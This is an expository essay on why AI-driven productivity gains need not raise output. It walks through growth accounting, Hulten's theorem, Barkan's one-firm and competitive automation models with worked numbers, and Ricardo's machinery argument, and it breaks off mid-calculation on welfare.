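# Why productivity gains from AI do not always translate into economic growth: an idealised model of a new technology

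## Productivity, output and growth: what the terms mean and why economists link them

Productivity is the ratio of what an economy, a firm or a machine produces to what it uses to produce it. Productivity growth is the main reason that people in rich countries consume many times what their great-great-grandparents did. Economists usually assume that a technology which raises productivity also raises output and growth, and many people expect artificial intelligence to do the same. In theory, though, a better technology can reduce output. In *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, Casey Barkan (2024) built a model economy in which automation improves and the only employer's profit rises, but total output falls by about 40%. This raises the questions of which conditions allow a gain in productivity to raise output, and which allow a gain in output to lead to lasting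 growth.

### Output and three kinds of productivity

Output means everything an economy produces in a period, valued at constant prices so that inflation is not mistaken for higher production. The usual measure is real gross domestic product (GDP). It excludes what firms buy from one another and use up in production, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted at both the mill and the bakery.

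Productivity has several meanings that are easy to confuse. Engineers and AI developers mostly mean the productivity of a technology, which is how much one unit of it produces. For automation, Barkan calls this A_auto, the amount of product that one unit of capital makes with nobody working alongside it. If the capital is a computer running an AI model, A_auto rises when a better model runs on the same hardware.

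*Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, defines labour productivity as output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP) as the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. TFP is a remainder and is not observed directly.

A small invented economy with ten machines shows how far these measures can diverge from output. Last year people worked 1,000 hours on the machines and made 2,000 units of product. The machines could also have run unattended, but each would have made only 100 units, so nobody ran them that way. This year better software lets each unattended machine make 150 units, and the owner switches all ten over, with people still working 250 hours on maintenance.

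| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units an unattended machine makes | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Hours worked | 1,000 | 250 | −75% |
| Output per hour | 2 | 6 | +200% |
| TFP (index; method below) | 100 | 189 | +89% |
| Output | 2,000 | 1,500 | −25% |

All three kinds of productivity have risen, two of them enormously, but the economy produces a quarter less. The switch gives up 500 units of output and saves the wages for 750 hours of work, so it raises the owner's profit whenever an hour of work costs more than two-thirds of a unit.

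In real statistics too, output per hour can rise while output falls, even without a new technology. In the second quarter of 2020, during the first pandemic lockdowns, US businesses outside farming produced 11.2% less than a year earlier. Hours worked fell by more, 13.6%, so output per hour rose by 2.8%. Measured from the previous quarter at an annual rate, output per hour rose by 10.1%, the largest quarterly gain since 1971 according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2020). Output fell more in that quarter than in any other since the series began in 1947.

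A one-time rise in output differs from a lasting rise in its growth rate. Suppose output grows by 2% a year, and a new technology then makes everything 10% more productive, once. Output jumps by 10% and then grows by 2% a year again, staying 10% above the path it would otherwise have followed. Economists call this a level effect. Long-run growth is the rate at which output keeps rising once the economy has adjusted to a change. If a technology instead raised that rate from 2% to 3%, output would also be about 10% above the old path after ten years, but after fifty years it would be 63% above it, compared with 10% for the level effect.

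### From output per hour to output growth

Output equals output per hour multiplied by the number of hours. For small percentage changes the multiplication turns into a sum:

growth of output ≈ growth of output per hour + growth of hours worked

(For large changes one has to multiply: in the 2020 figures, 1.028 × 0.864 gives 0.888, the 11.2% fall.) This relationship between output, hours and output per hour is true by definition, and it is the main reason economists link productivity with growth. Between 1987 and 2025 the output of US private businesses outside farming grew by 2.9% a year, of which output per hour supplied 2.0 points and hours 0.9, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Hours cannot outgrow the working population for long, so over several decades most of the growth has to come from output per hour. Its share has been even larger since the end of 2019. Output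 outside farming has grown by 2.7% a year over that period, with 2.3 points from output per hour and 0.4 from hours, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

Official forecasts use the same sum. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, expects real GDP to grow by 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028. Generative AI's effect on productivity is one of the factors supporting that figure, and slower growth of the labour force, as net immigration falls, is one of those holding it back. For the longer run, the office projects potential output, which is what the economy would produce if everyone who wanted work had it. The February projections in CBO (2026) show potential output growing by 2.1% a year up to 2030 and, because productivity growth slows, by 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036.

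Output growth is the sum of growth in output per hour and growth in hours worked, so an extra point of productivity growth adds a full point to output growth only if the productivity gain does not affect hours. In the United States, according to BLS figures, output per hour grew by 2.2% a year in the 1990s and by 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2007, and TFP growth rose from 0.9% to 1.3%. Output growth nonetheless fell from 4.0% to 2.8%, because growth in hours fell from 1.7% a year to almost nothing. These figures do not show that higher productivity caused the weakness in hours.

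### Growth accounting

Why does output per hour rise? People may have more machines to work with, or they may be more skilled, or they may produce more with the same machines and skills. Growth accounting is the standard way to separate these sources. It starts from a production function, a formula for how much output a given quantity of inputs yields. The most common one carries the names of Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who proposed it in 1928:

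Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and A is TFP. The exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much output depends on capital. If α is one third, 10% more capital with the same labour raises output by about 3.2%, and 10% more labour with the same capital raises it by about 6.6%. Increasing both by 10% raises output by exactly 10%, a property economists call constant returns to scale. A multiplies everything, so a 10% rise in A raises output by 10% with no extra inputs.

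In growth rates the formula becomes:

growth of Y ≈ growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow used measurements of output, capital and labour to calculate the growth of A as the output growth that changes in capital and labour do not explain. BLS still follows his method. In the invented economy, capital stays at ten machines and hours fall to a quarter of their old level. With α at one third, the loss of labour alone would have cut output to about 40% of its old level (0.25 to the power two-thirds). Output is at 75%, so by the formula, A is 89% higher.

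Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides leaves three sources of growth in output per hour: TFP, extra capital per hour (weighted by α), and the make-up of the workforce. The workforce term rises when more educated or more experienced people work a larger share of the hours. For US private businesses outside farming in 2025, BLS estimates that TFP contributed 0.8 points, capital per hour 0.9 and the make-up of the workforce 0.4. Apart from rounding, these add up to the 2.2% growth in output per hour. Hours grew by 0.4%, so output grew by 2.6%. The workforce term also helps explain the puzzle of 2020, when it grew by 2.8% because businesses shed less-skilled workers. This raised average output per hour even though nobody had become better at their job.

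TFP is a remainder, so it includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and shifts of resources between firms as well as technology. Calculating it also requires a value for α, which statisticians take from capital's share of income. That value is right only if markets are perfectly competitive, so that each input earns its marginal product, the amount that the last unit of it adds to output. If employers can pay workers less than their marginal product, labour's share of income understates how much output depends on labour, and this error distorts the TFP estimate.

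### Hulten's theorem

Growth accounting treats the economy as one large producer and looks backwards. Somebody who wants to know what a better technology in one activity will do to the whole economy needs a way of scaling up. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, supplied it. In an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total output by the size of the gain multiplied by that activity's sales as a share of GDP:

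ΔY / Y ≈ (sales of the activity / GDP) × ΔA / A

If translation agencies have sales worth 1% of GDP and AI makes them 20% more productive, output rises by about 0.2% (1% × 20%). The same formula works for losses. In a worked example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10% less productive. Some labour moves into the damaged activity to make up for part of the shortfall, and total output falls by about 2%.

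Sales include what firms sell to one another, but GDP does not, so the weights can add up to more than one across the whole economy. Suppose carmakers produce the only final good, worth 100, and buy steel worth 40 to make it. If steelmaking and carmaking both become 1% more productive, output rises by 1.4%, because car plants have more steel and also get more out of it.

The weights in Hulten's formula are reliable only for small changes. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi note in their *Research Agenda* that the whole US electricity industry and the retailer Walmart each have sales of roughly 3% of GDP. The formula therefore gives them the same importance, although almost everyone would expect losing most of the country's electricity to do more harm than losing most of Walmart. This limits how precisely the formula can forecast the effects of a technology that might transform a large part of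 the economy at once.

The direction of the effect is more certain, because it does not depend on the change being small. In an economy with a fixed amount of labour and capital, an improvement in technology leaves people able to make everything they made before, since nobody has to use it, and may let them make more. If the economy is efficient, meaning it always ends up at the best available combination of goods, the best option after the improvement must be at least as good as the best option before it. Better technology therefore cannot lower output in such an economy.

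This argument depends largely on the economy being efficient, as a three-page proof in Mukoyama (2021), *Hulten's Theorem*, shows. Under perfect competition, firms and households that each respond only to prices reach the same outcome that an all-knowing planner would choose to make consumers as well off as possible (the first welfare theorem). With a suitable choice of units, the planner's objective is output itself. Mukoyama then asks how much the objective rises when one activity improves slightly. With unchanged inputs, the activity makes slightly more, and the extra product is worth its price, which gives the sales share in the formula. People and materials may also move between activities, but these moves add almost nothing when the improvement is small, because the planner had already allocated work so that the last hour in one activity was worth as much as the last hour in any other.

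### What the theorem holds fixed

Each condition in that argument is a place where a real economy, or a model of one, can depart from it.

- Hours worked. Mukoyama's workers supply the same labour whatever the wage. If people can choose to work less, hours may fall when a technology improves, and output with them. This can happen even in an efficient economy, where people might take their gains as free time; output would fall, and nobody would have reason to complain. It is less benign if hours fall because wages do. Barkan notes that nearly all earlier models of automation hold the supply of labour fixed, which rules out either case from the start.

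- Prices that reflect true costs. An hour of work has to cost an employer what that hour could produce elsewhere, and goods have to sell for what they cost to make. Taxes, monopoly and wages set above or below their competitive level all break this. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, show that in such economies the movement of resources between firms no longer washes out. It can add to the direct gain from a better technology or eat into it. The distortions may be large: Baqaee and Farhi estimate that removing the markups of US firms, the excess of their prices over their costs, would raise TFP by about 15%, though they warn that the data behind the figure are imperfect.

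- The capital stock. Hulten's gain is what the economy gets from the same labour and capital. Normally this understates the benefit, because higher output pays for more investment. For the United States between 1948 and 1966, the usual method credits productivity with 34% of output growth. Hulten calculated that counting the capital which productivity gains had themselves brought about raises the share to nearly 64%. The same channel can work in reverse if a technology cuts the incomes out of which people save.

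- Enough spending. The theorem concerns what an economy can produce, and takes for granted that somebody buys it. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, points out that this is reasonable for modest improvements in particular sectors, after which displaced workers find jobs elsewhere and go on spending. If automation took away most wages at once, actual output could fall short of potential output.

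- A level, not a rate. A 20% improvement in an activity with a 5% sales share makes output 1% higher, once. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.1 points a year to growth, and then the addition stops. Forecasts of AI's effect often quote such annual figures, and as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes of its own calculator, the rate does not apply beyond the chosen period. For growth to stay higher, the improvements themselves have to keep coming faster than before.

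## A one-firm economy in which better automation lowers output

In *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, Casey Barkan, a physicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes an economy in which two of the conditions behind Hulten's theorem fail. People can work less when their pay falls, and a single firm does all the hiring, so it can hold the wage below what an hour of work is worth. The quantity of capital stays fixed, as it does in the theorem. The model is small enough to solve by hand, so the reader can follow the fall in output step by step.

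### The firm, the households and the two technologies

One firm makes and sells the economy's only product and is the only employer, so it is both a monopolist and a monopsonist. Other people own the firm and its capital. The workers live on their wages alone and spend all of them on the product.

Barkan measures everything in units of the product, so a wage of 2 means one unit of labour earns enough to buy two units of product. The firm's two kinds of market power therefore have the same effect, because charging more for the product and paying less for labour both reduce what a wage buys.

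The economy has a fixed amount of capital, K, which includes the computers that run AI. The firm can put each machine to either of two uses:

- Old technology: output = A_old × K^α × L^(1−α)
- Automation: output = A_auto × K

The first line is the Cobb-Douglas formula from growth accounting. It describes the old technology, which needs both machines and people and makes nothing without labour. In the second line, machines run without people, and each unit of capital adds the same output. A_auto starts at zero and rises as AI improves. Nothing else changes from outside the economy, so any change in output comes from the improvement in automation and people's response to it.

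The households decide how much to work. Barkan gives them a utility function, a formula that ranks combinations of consumption c and free time ℓ:

U = (c + c₀)^γ × ℓ^(1−γ)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that households put on consumption. The constant c₀ acts like consumption that they have without working. Because of it, the first hour of work is not worth doing at a very low wage. Working out the best choice at each wage gives the labour supply curve, which is the wage the firm has to pay to get L units of labour:

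w = w_min / (1 − L / (γ × L_max))

L_max is the most labour households could physically provide, and w_min is the reservation wage (not a legal minimum wage), below which nobody works. As the firm hires more labour, the wage rises slowly at first, then without limit as L approaches γ × L_max.

Barkan suggests that c₀ may describe people's tastes or an income from outside the labour market, such as a universal basic income. The income reading does not fit the paper's numbers, in which c₀ works out at 1,000 and the whole economy produces 100. A negative c₀ would describe people who need a minimum amount of consumption to survive, and who stop working below w_min because they starve. Barkan reports nearly identical results for that case, but they are less secure than the main result because the printed formula gives an upward-sloping curve while the text next to it describes a downward-sloping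 one.

### How the firm divides its capital and chooses employment

Suppose the firm has hired L units of labour and has to decide which machines to automate. An extra unit of capital in the old technology adds α × A_old × (L/K_old)^(1−α) to output, where K_old is the capital already used alongside people. This amount falls as K_old grows, because the same people are spread over more machines. An extra unit of automated capital always adds A_auto.

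While A_auto is lower than what the last machine adds in the old technology, the firm automates nothing. Once A_auto is higher, it moves machines across until the two amounts are equal, which leaves

K_old = L × (α × A_old / A_auto)^(1/(1−α))

working with people, or the whole stock K if the formula gives more than that. Each unit of labour therefore has a set amount of capital to work with, and that amount shrinks as automation improves.

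With α at one half, the value in Barkan's example, total output after this reshuffle has a simple form, which Barkan derives in the follow-up post *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive*:

output = (A_old² / (4 × A_auto)) × L + A_auto × K

The second term is what the machines would make if the firm automated all of them. The first is what people add to that. A higher A_auto raises the second term and lowers the first, because every machine that a person uses could now make more by itself.

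The firm then chooses L to maximise its profit, which is output minus wages and the rent on capital. It uses the whole capital stock however much labour it hires, so the rent is fixed and does not affect this choice. The firm hires until the last unit of labour adds as much to output as it adds to the wage bill.

All labour earns the same wage, so to attract one more unit the firm has to raise pay for everybody it already employs. Hiring that unit therefore adds more to the wage bill than the unit's own wage. As a result, a monopsonist stops hiring while an extra unit of labour would still be worth more to it than the wage.

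### The example in numbers

Barkan sets α = 0.5, γ = 0.5, w_min = 2, K = 50 and L_max = 500, and chooses A_old so that the last unit of capital in the old technology adds exactly 1 to output before automation arrives. The paper reports A_old as about 3.01, but the stated condition gives about 3.09, which the figures here use. Automation then becomes profitable when A_auto passes 1.

Before that point the firm employs 21 units of labour at a wage of 2.18. Output is 100. Workers take home 45.8 of it, and 54.2 remains for the owners of the firm and of the capital. (The paper writes this division of output with a minus sign in front of profit, which is a slip: wages, rent and profit add up to output.)

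| A_auto | Capital left in the old technology | Labour | Wage | Output | Wage bill | Profit before capital rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 50 | 21.0 | 2.18 | 100 | 45.8 | 54.2 |
| 1.05 | 33.1 | 15.3 | 2.13 | 87.3 | 32.7 | 54.6 |
| 1.10 | 19.3 | 9.8 | 2.08 | 76.2 | 20.4 | 55.8 |
| 1.15 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 2.04 | 66.6 | 9.0 | 57.7 |
| 1.19 | 0 | 0 | none | 59.6 | 0 | 59.6 |
| 1.50 | 0 | 0 | none | 75 | 0 | 75 |
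| 2.00 | 0 | 0 | none | 100 | 0 | 100 |

As the productivity of automation rises by 19%, from 1 to 1.19, employment falls to zero and output falls by two-fifths. After that, output is 50 × A_auto, so it recovers steadily but does not return to 100 until automation is twice as productive as it was when the firm first used it.

Profit before rent rises in every row after the first. Output per unit of labour also rises, as in the invented economy with ten machines. It more than triples between A_auto = 1 and A_auto = 1.15, while total output falls by a third.

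The wage falls by only 8%, from 2.18 to the reservation wage of 2, but that is enough to reduce employment from 21 to zero. Households in the example start out very close to not working at all. They supply 21 of a possible 500 units of labour, and the firm pays them only 9% more than their reservation wage.

### Why the firm earns more by producing less

When A_auto = 1, the last unit of labour adds 2.38 to output. It also adds 2.38 to the wage bill, with 2.18 for its own wage and 0.20 in higher pay for everyone else. When A_auto rises to 1.05, the machines that go with this unit could make 5% more if they ran unattended, so the labour now adds only 2.27. The firm is losing money on it, so it cuts employment to 15.3 units, where the last unit again costs no more than it adds.

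If the firm had kept all 21 units of labour and just rearranged its machines, output would have risen only from 100 to 100.1, because the first machines to switch were almost exactly as useful in the old technology as they are in the new one. But the firm also uses 5.7 fewer units of labour, each worth 2.27, which lowers output by 12.8. Output therefore falls by 12.7, to 87.3. The wage bill falls by 13.2, so the firm is better off by about 0.4.

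Over the whole transition, the economy loses 40.4 units of product and the firm saves 45.8 in wages, so the owners gain 5.4. The owners count wages as a cost, but for the economy as a whole, wages are the part of output that goes to workers, and the firm has no reason to preserve that part.

This also limits what redistribution could do. Barkan points out that proposals such as a universal basic income take for granted that AI leaves more to share out. At the bottom of the slump in this example there is less. If the owners handed over every unit they had gained, the former workers would have 5.4 between them, where they used to earn 45.8. Making up their whole loss would leave the owners with 13.8, about a quarter of what they started with. (The former workers do have more free time, which output does not count.)

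### The same argument without the equations

The follow-up post on *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* credits the basic argument to Artūrs Kaņepājs, who published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in October 2023. Kaņepājs reduced the owners' decision to one inequality. Write s for the labour share, the fraction of income paid as wages. Before automation the owners receive the rest, (1 − s) × Y_old. If they automate everything and pay no wages, they receive all of the new output. So they gain from automating whenever

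Y_new > (1 − s) × Y_old

The labour share in most economies is between 50% and 70%, according to Kaņepājs. Owners could therefore profit from full automation even if it cut total output by nearly the same percentage.

In Barkan's example s is 45.8%, so the inequality holds once fully automated production exceeds 54.2, which happens at A_auto = 1.08. A firm that had to either keep all its workers or replace them all would switch at that point, and its output would immediately drop by 46%. Barkan's firm can automate one machine at a time, which is more profitable than either extreme and makes output fall more slowly and slightly less.

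The inequality doesn't explain why the dismissed workers produce nothing afterwards, and most of the discussion under Kaņepājs's post was about this. One reader asked for a case in which output would actually be expected to fall. Kaņepājs gave the example of a taxi company whose drivers are also its passengers. The owners automate if this gives them more or better rides for themselves, and the drivers lose both their pay and their access to taxis. The reader replied that the example was too far from reality to be informative, because the company needs no fuel or cars, its staff buy only taxi rides, and it is the only employer, which is unusual even in communist countries. The reader thought perfect competition would be a better place to start.

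Kaņepājs conceded that there is no problem if displaced workers can find other jobs, possibly in other industries, as they have over several generations. The argument concerns an economy in which automation is complete and no other jobs exist. Kaņepājs did not concede the point about competition, arguing that firms that automate would drive out those that do not. The cost of inputs such as fuel would not change much either, though large fixed costs might.

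The reader had the stronger argument about jobs, since the inequality assumes what most economists doubt. Barkan's model partly fills this gap. Its workers do not need to be shut out of every job, because they leave when the firm no longer finds it worthwhile to pay them what their time is worth to them. The reply about competition is also stronger than it may have seemed at the time, since Barkan first believed that the fall in output required market power and has since withdrawn that view.

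As a remedy, Kaņepājs proposed requiring owners who automate to pass a fraction t of the new output to their former employees. Owners then gain from automating only if (1 − t) × Y_new > (1 − s) × Y_old. If t equals the old labour share s, the condition becomes Y_new > Y_old, so owners automate only when output rises, and the former employees receive the same share of a larger total. In Barkan's example, a firm facing the all-or-nothing choice and a 45.8% transfer would wait to automate until A_auto reached 2.

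Barkan similarly suggests requiring the firm to make welfare payments to the people it leaves unemployed, with the amount rising and falling with unemployment. Barkan guesses that the firm would then delay automating until it could do so without reducing output, but leaves the calculation to later work. In practice, such a policy would also have to deal with firms that automate gradually, or that start with no employees and so have nobody to compensate.

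### Ricardo's machine

The English economist David Ricardo made this argument in 1821, in a chapter added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Ricardo had at first assumed that machinery benefited everyone, but in this chapter he withdrew that opinion as far as workers were concerned and gave a numerical example to show why.

A capitalist owns £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for a year's labour. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. The capitalist is as rich as before and still takes £2,000. But only £5,500 is left to pay for labour the following year, and the machine and the smaller workforce need to produce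 only £7,500 a year to keep the profit at £2,000. Yearly production has halved at no loss to the capitalist.

Ricardo distinguished gross produce, which is everything made in the year, from net produce, the part that goes to the owners of land and capital. These correspond to output and profit before capital rent in Barkan's table. Machinery comes into use whenever it raises net produce, even if it lowers gross produce.

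Later economists disputed this for more than a century. Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, proved Ricardo right, provided that the supply of labour adjusts to keep wages at subsistence level. Rent and interest then rise, but the total wage bill falls by more as the population shrinks, so output drops. In Barkan's model households choose to stay at home instead, but in both cases the drop depends on the labour supply falling when labour earns less.

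Ricardo did not conclude that anyone should discourage machinery. His example assumed a sudden discovery that pulls existing capital away from workers. He thought real inventions came gradually and mostly determined where newly saved capital went. He also expected the higher net produce to lead to more saving, which would before long return demand for labour to its original level.

### How large, how sudden and how lasting

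Barkan presents the model only as a counterexample, and warns that it is too simple to be fitted to real data. The 40% fall is not a forecast, although Barkan compares it with the 30% fall in American output during the Great Depression. Its size depends on the numbers chosen for the model, and Barkan says some choices produce no fall.

The size of the fall in output depends heavily on the reservation wage, w_min. If w_min is 0.2 instead of 2, with the other settings unchanged and A_old chosen by the same rule as before, the firm starts with 95 units of labour and pays them about 60% more than their reservation wage. Output still falls when A_auto passes 1, but only by about 5%. It is lowest when A_auto is 1.3 and is back at 100 by 1.7, with half of the original labour still at work. If the reservation wage is zero, households supply the same labour at any wage and output never falls. The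 model therefore gives good reason to think that output can fall, but almost no information about how far.

Barkan's second claim is that the change is abrupt. Nothing happens while A_auto climbs from 0 to 1, so AI could become quite advanced with no visible effect on the economy until a large restructuring began. The model does include this delay, which is worrying for anybody who hopes to see trouble coming in the economic data. However, the caption to one of Barkan's charts describes employment as jumping from about 20 to 0, while the table above shows a steep slide. How long the slide would take depends on how fast A_auto grows, which the model doesn't specify. If A_auto doubled every year, the slide would last three months and output would be back at its old level after one year. If A_auto grew by 5% a year, the slide would take three and a half years and the whole slump about fourteen.

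The speed of improvement also determines whether the model applies. Barkan defends the fixed capital stock on the ground that technology may improve much faster than firms can build machines. That is reasonable for a one-year slump but not for a fourteen-year one, during which investment could add a great deal to the capital stock. The slump should therefore be short where the assumption is sound. A reader of the follow-up post similarly commented that constant capital makes the result most relevant to a very fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in what AI can do.

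Barkan responds that even a short slump could do lasting damage if people went hungry, and that a fall of this size would probably set off a financial crisis. If the crisis stopped the research that improves AI, A_auto would stall somewhere between 1 and 2 and the economy would be stuck with lower output. The model cannot show such a stall, because in it A_auto rises regardless of output.

The model also assumes that every machine can switch from the old technology to automation at no cost. This is nearly true of computers, since a better AI model can run on existing hardware, but not of lorries or looms. Barkan acknowledges the problem and mentions the opposite extreme, in work by Klaus Prettner and David Bloom, where automation needs its own kind of capital, which has to be built up from zero.

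The difference matters because automation harms workers in Barkan's model only by taking away the machines they use. If the existing machines could not be converted and automation ran on new ones, the 21 units of labour would keep their 50 units of capital. The last unit of labour would add as much output as before, and the firm would have no reason to cut pay or employment. Output would be 100 plus whatever the new machines made. The real economy lies between these extremes. Computer work is closest to Barkan's case, but even an accountant's desktop computer is not the hardware that runs a large AI model. AI and workers compete for new investment, electricity and chips more than for existing equipment.

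The model's capital stock is fixed, and the follow-up post on *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* acknowledges that this assumption rules out using such a model to study long-run growth. In the model, output falls temporarily and then recovers. Once nobody works, output is 50 × A_auto, so it grows exactly as fast as automation improves, at a rate that Barkan assumes. By contrast, in models with competitive markets and capital that can accumulate, automation leads to growth without limit in the long run. Barkan leaves open whether that prediction would hold if a single firm did all the hiring.

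## Why output falls: workers supply less labour when wages fall

Output falls in the model because households work less when wages fall. In April 2025 Barkan ruled out the single firm's market power as the cause with a second version of the model, in which any number of firms compete for workers, machines and customers. Output still falls in that version when automation improves, and for the same reason.

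### The same economy with competing firms

The two technologies and the stock of machines stay the same, and the workers still own no machines, but pay changes. Competing firms bid for labour until it earns its marginal product, and they do the same for machines, which leaves no profit. The number of firms doesn't matter, because under constant returns to scale ten firms with a tenth of the inputs each produce as much in total as one firm with all of them.

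The labour supply curve is also the old one, turned round to give labour for each wage:

L = γ × L_max × (1 − w_min / w)

As before, firms start to automate once A_auto passes what the last machine adds to output in the old technology. Call that value the threshold. Above it, a machine rents for A_auto, since that is what it would make unattended, and with α at one half the wage is

w = A_old² / (4 × A_auto)

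As automation improves, the wage therefore falls in inverse proportion to A_auto. When A_auto is 10% above the threshold, the wage is about 9% below its old level (1/1.1 ≈ 0.91). Households work less as the wage falls, and the last of them stop working when it reaches the reservation wage, w_min. From then on, all output goes to the owners of capital.

Here is what happens with the numbers of the one-firm example, changing nothing except the competition.

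| A_auto | Output with one firm | Output with competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 100 | 107.6 |
| 1.05 | 87.3 | 107.6 |
| 1.10 | 76.2 | 96.6 |
| 1.15 | 66.6 | 75.6 |
| 1.19 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| 2.00 | 100 | 100 |

Output falls by more when firms compete for workers, 45% instead of 40% with a single employer. Competing firms start with 24.3 units of labour at a wage of 2.22, compared with 21.0 units at 2.18 for the single firm, so output is higher before automation. It then falls to the same level in both cases, because the point at which the last worker leaves doesn't depend on the number of employers. That worker leaves when the machines used with an hour of labour would produce more on their own than that hour's output minus the reservation wage. Employers' market power therefore does not cause the fall in output.

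### Why the loss comes before the gain

Switching to the first machines brings almost no gain, as in the one-firm economy. Hulten's formula gives the same result because automation's share of sales is zero at the threshold.

Wages fall even before the share grows. Every machine still used with a worker could now bring in slightly more income without one, so keeping it there costs the employer slightly more. This lowers the worker's wage, which is what remains after the cost of the machine.

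If hours are fixed, a 1% improvement past the threshold raises output by 0.005%, and a 10% improvement raises it by 0.45%. If people instead offer 1% less labour when the wage falls by 1%, the 1% improvement lowers output by 0.5% and the 10% improvement lowers it by 4.1%. For small improvements, the gain grows with the square of the improvement, while the loss from shorter hours grows in proportion to it, so the loss is larger at first.

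Output dips just after the threshold if the labour supply curve slopes upwards, meaning that people work even slightly less when pay falls. This is true with or without a reservation wage.

### How far output falls

The labour supply elasticity is the percentage change in the hours people offer when the wage changes by one per cent. In Barkan's model, the elasticity at the start is 1/(*r* − 1), where *r* is the ratio of the starting wage to the reservation wage. Let *a* be A_auto divided by its threshold value, so that automation begins at *a* = 1.

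With α at one half, workers and owners each begin with half of output. The machines are fixed in number and each now rents for *a* times as much, so the owners' income is *a* times its old level. Workers earn a wage that is 1/a of the old one, for labour that is (r − a)/(r − 1) of the old amount. Multiplying these two and adding the owners' part gives output relative to its starting level:

½ × [ (r/a − 1) / (r − 1) + a ]   for *a* between 1 and *r*

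a / 2   for *a* above *r*

The table shows the deepest point for several values of *r*. The last column shows a case with no reservation wage, where the elasticity stays at its starting value however low the wage goes.

| Starting wage ÷ reservation wage (*r*) | Elasticity at the start | Largest fall in output | *a* at the lowest point | *a* when output is back | Largest fall if the elasticity stays constant |
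|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 40% | 1.20 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 25% | 1.50 | 2.00 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 8.6% | 1.41 | 2.00 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 1.22 | 1.50 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.7% | 1.12 | 1.25 | 0.6% |

For elasticities (ε) up to about 1.6, the largest fall is ½ × (√(1 + ε) − 1)². When ε is small, this is close to ε²/8, so halving the elasticity cuts the fall to roughly a quarter. When ε is above about 1.6, everybody stops working before the curve reaches its turning point, and the largest fall is 1 − r/2.

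The last two columns of falls nearly agree at the bottom of the table but differ a lot at the top. The small falls therefore depend only on how people respond to modest wage cuts, while the large ones also need a reservation wage just below the current wage. The choice of α also matters mainly for the large falls. If capital's share is one third, which is closer to the usual estimates, the largest fall at *r* = 2 barely changes, to 7.9%, but at *r* = 1.2 it becomes 52%.

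The example in Barkan's chart belongs in the first row, with *r* at 1.21 and a fall of 40%. Barkan chose those parameters to keep the arithmetic simple. In a more plausible case, Barkan sets labour before automation at half of its maximum, because a 40-hour week is about half of what a person could work. This corresponds to *r* = 2 and gives a fall of 8%, twice the drop in US GDP in the 2008 recession. The 40-hour week doesn't quite justify that choice, though. The "maximum" in the curve is the most that people would choose to work at an enormous wage, and the utility function behind it assumes they have twice that many hours available. Half of the maximum is therefore a quarter of what they could physically work. An elasticity of 1 may still be a reasonable guess, but it needs different evidence.

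### What measured elasticities imply

Most studies of how a whole workforce responds to changes in pay and taxes find elasticities well below 1, often between a quarter and a half. That puts the largest fall at somewhere between 0.7% and 2.5%, or about the size of a mild recession. Barkan's one-firm example has an elasticity of about 11 at the starting wage, and nobody has measured anything like that for a whole country. (People do leave a particular occupation that quickly when its pay drops, but they mostly go to other jobs and go on producing.)

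There is also some evidence from automation itself. *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines* (Hoon, 2019) cites estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how industrial robots affected local US labour markets between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5%. Robots change employers' demand for labour, so comparing the two falls shows how labour supply responds to wages. With 60 to 70% of adults in work, employment fell by about the same percentage as wages, which implies a labour supply elasticity of about 1. The model would then put the largest fall in output at 5 to 9%.

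That figure is probably too high as a measure of how much people choose to cut back their work when wages fall, because some of those who lost jobs to robots would have kept working for less if their employer had offered it. It may still be the better figure for forecasting output, since output falls when people stop working, whatever the reason.

All of these estimates come from wage changes of a few per cent. At the low point in the *r* = 2 row, wages have fallen by 29%, and nobody knows much about how a whole workforce would respond to that. People might leave in large numbers once pay dropped below welfare benefits, or they might work more. One reader of Barkan's post argued that people who saw their jobs going would want to save while their labour was still worth something. Barkan agreed that this could happen, and that people might also work longer to keep up their consumption as pay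 fell. Neither motive is in the model, where households don't save or look ahead. Both would delay the fall in output or make it smaller.

Most economists would accept the assumptions that produce some fall in output after a sudden, general automation of existing capital, but a fall of 40% requires assuming that households are almost indifferent to having a job.

### Lower output is not the same as lower welfare

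Output does not include the free time people gain when they stop working. The one-firm example shows how much this can matter, because its utility function assigns a value to households' time.

With c₀ at 1,000, households rank their choices as though they already had that much consumption. (The figure follows from a formula in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, w_min = ((1 − γ)/γ) × c₀/L_max.) Before automation they consume 45.8 units and have 479 units of free time. Afterwards they have no wages and 500 units of free time. With γ at one half, the payment x that would leave them exactly as well off solves

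(1,000 + x) × 500 = 1,045.8 × 479

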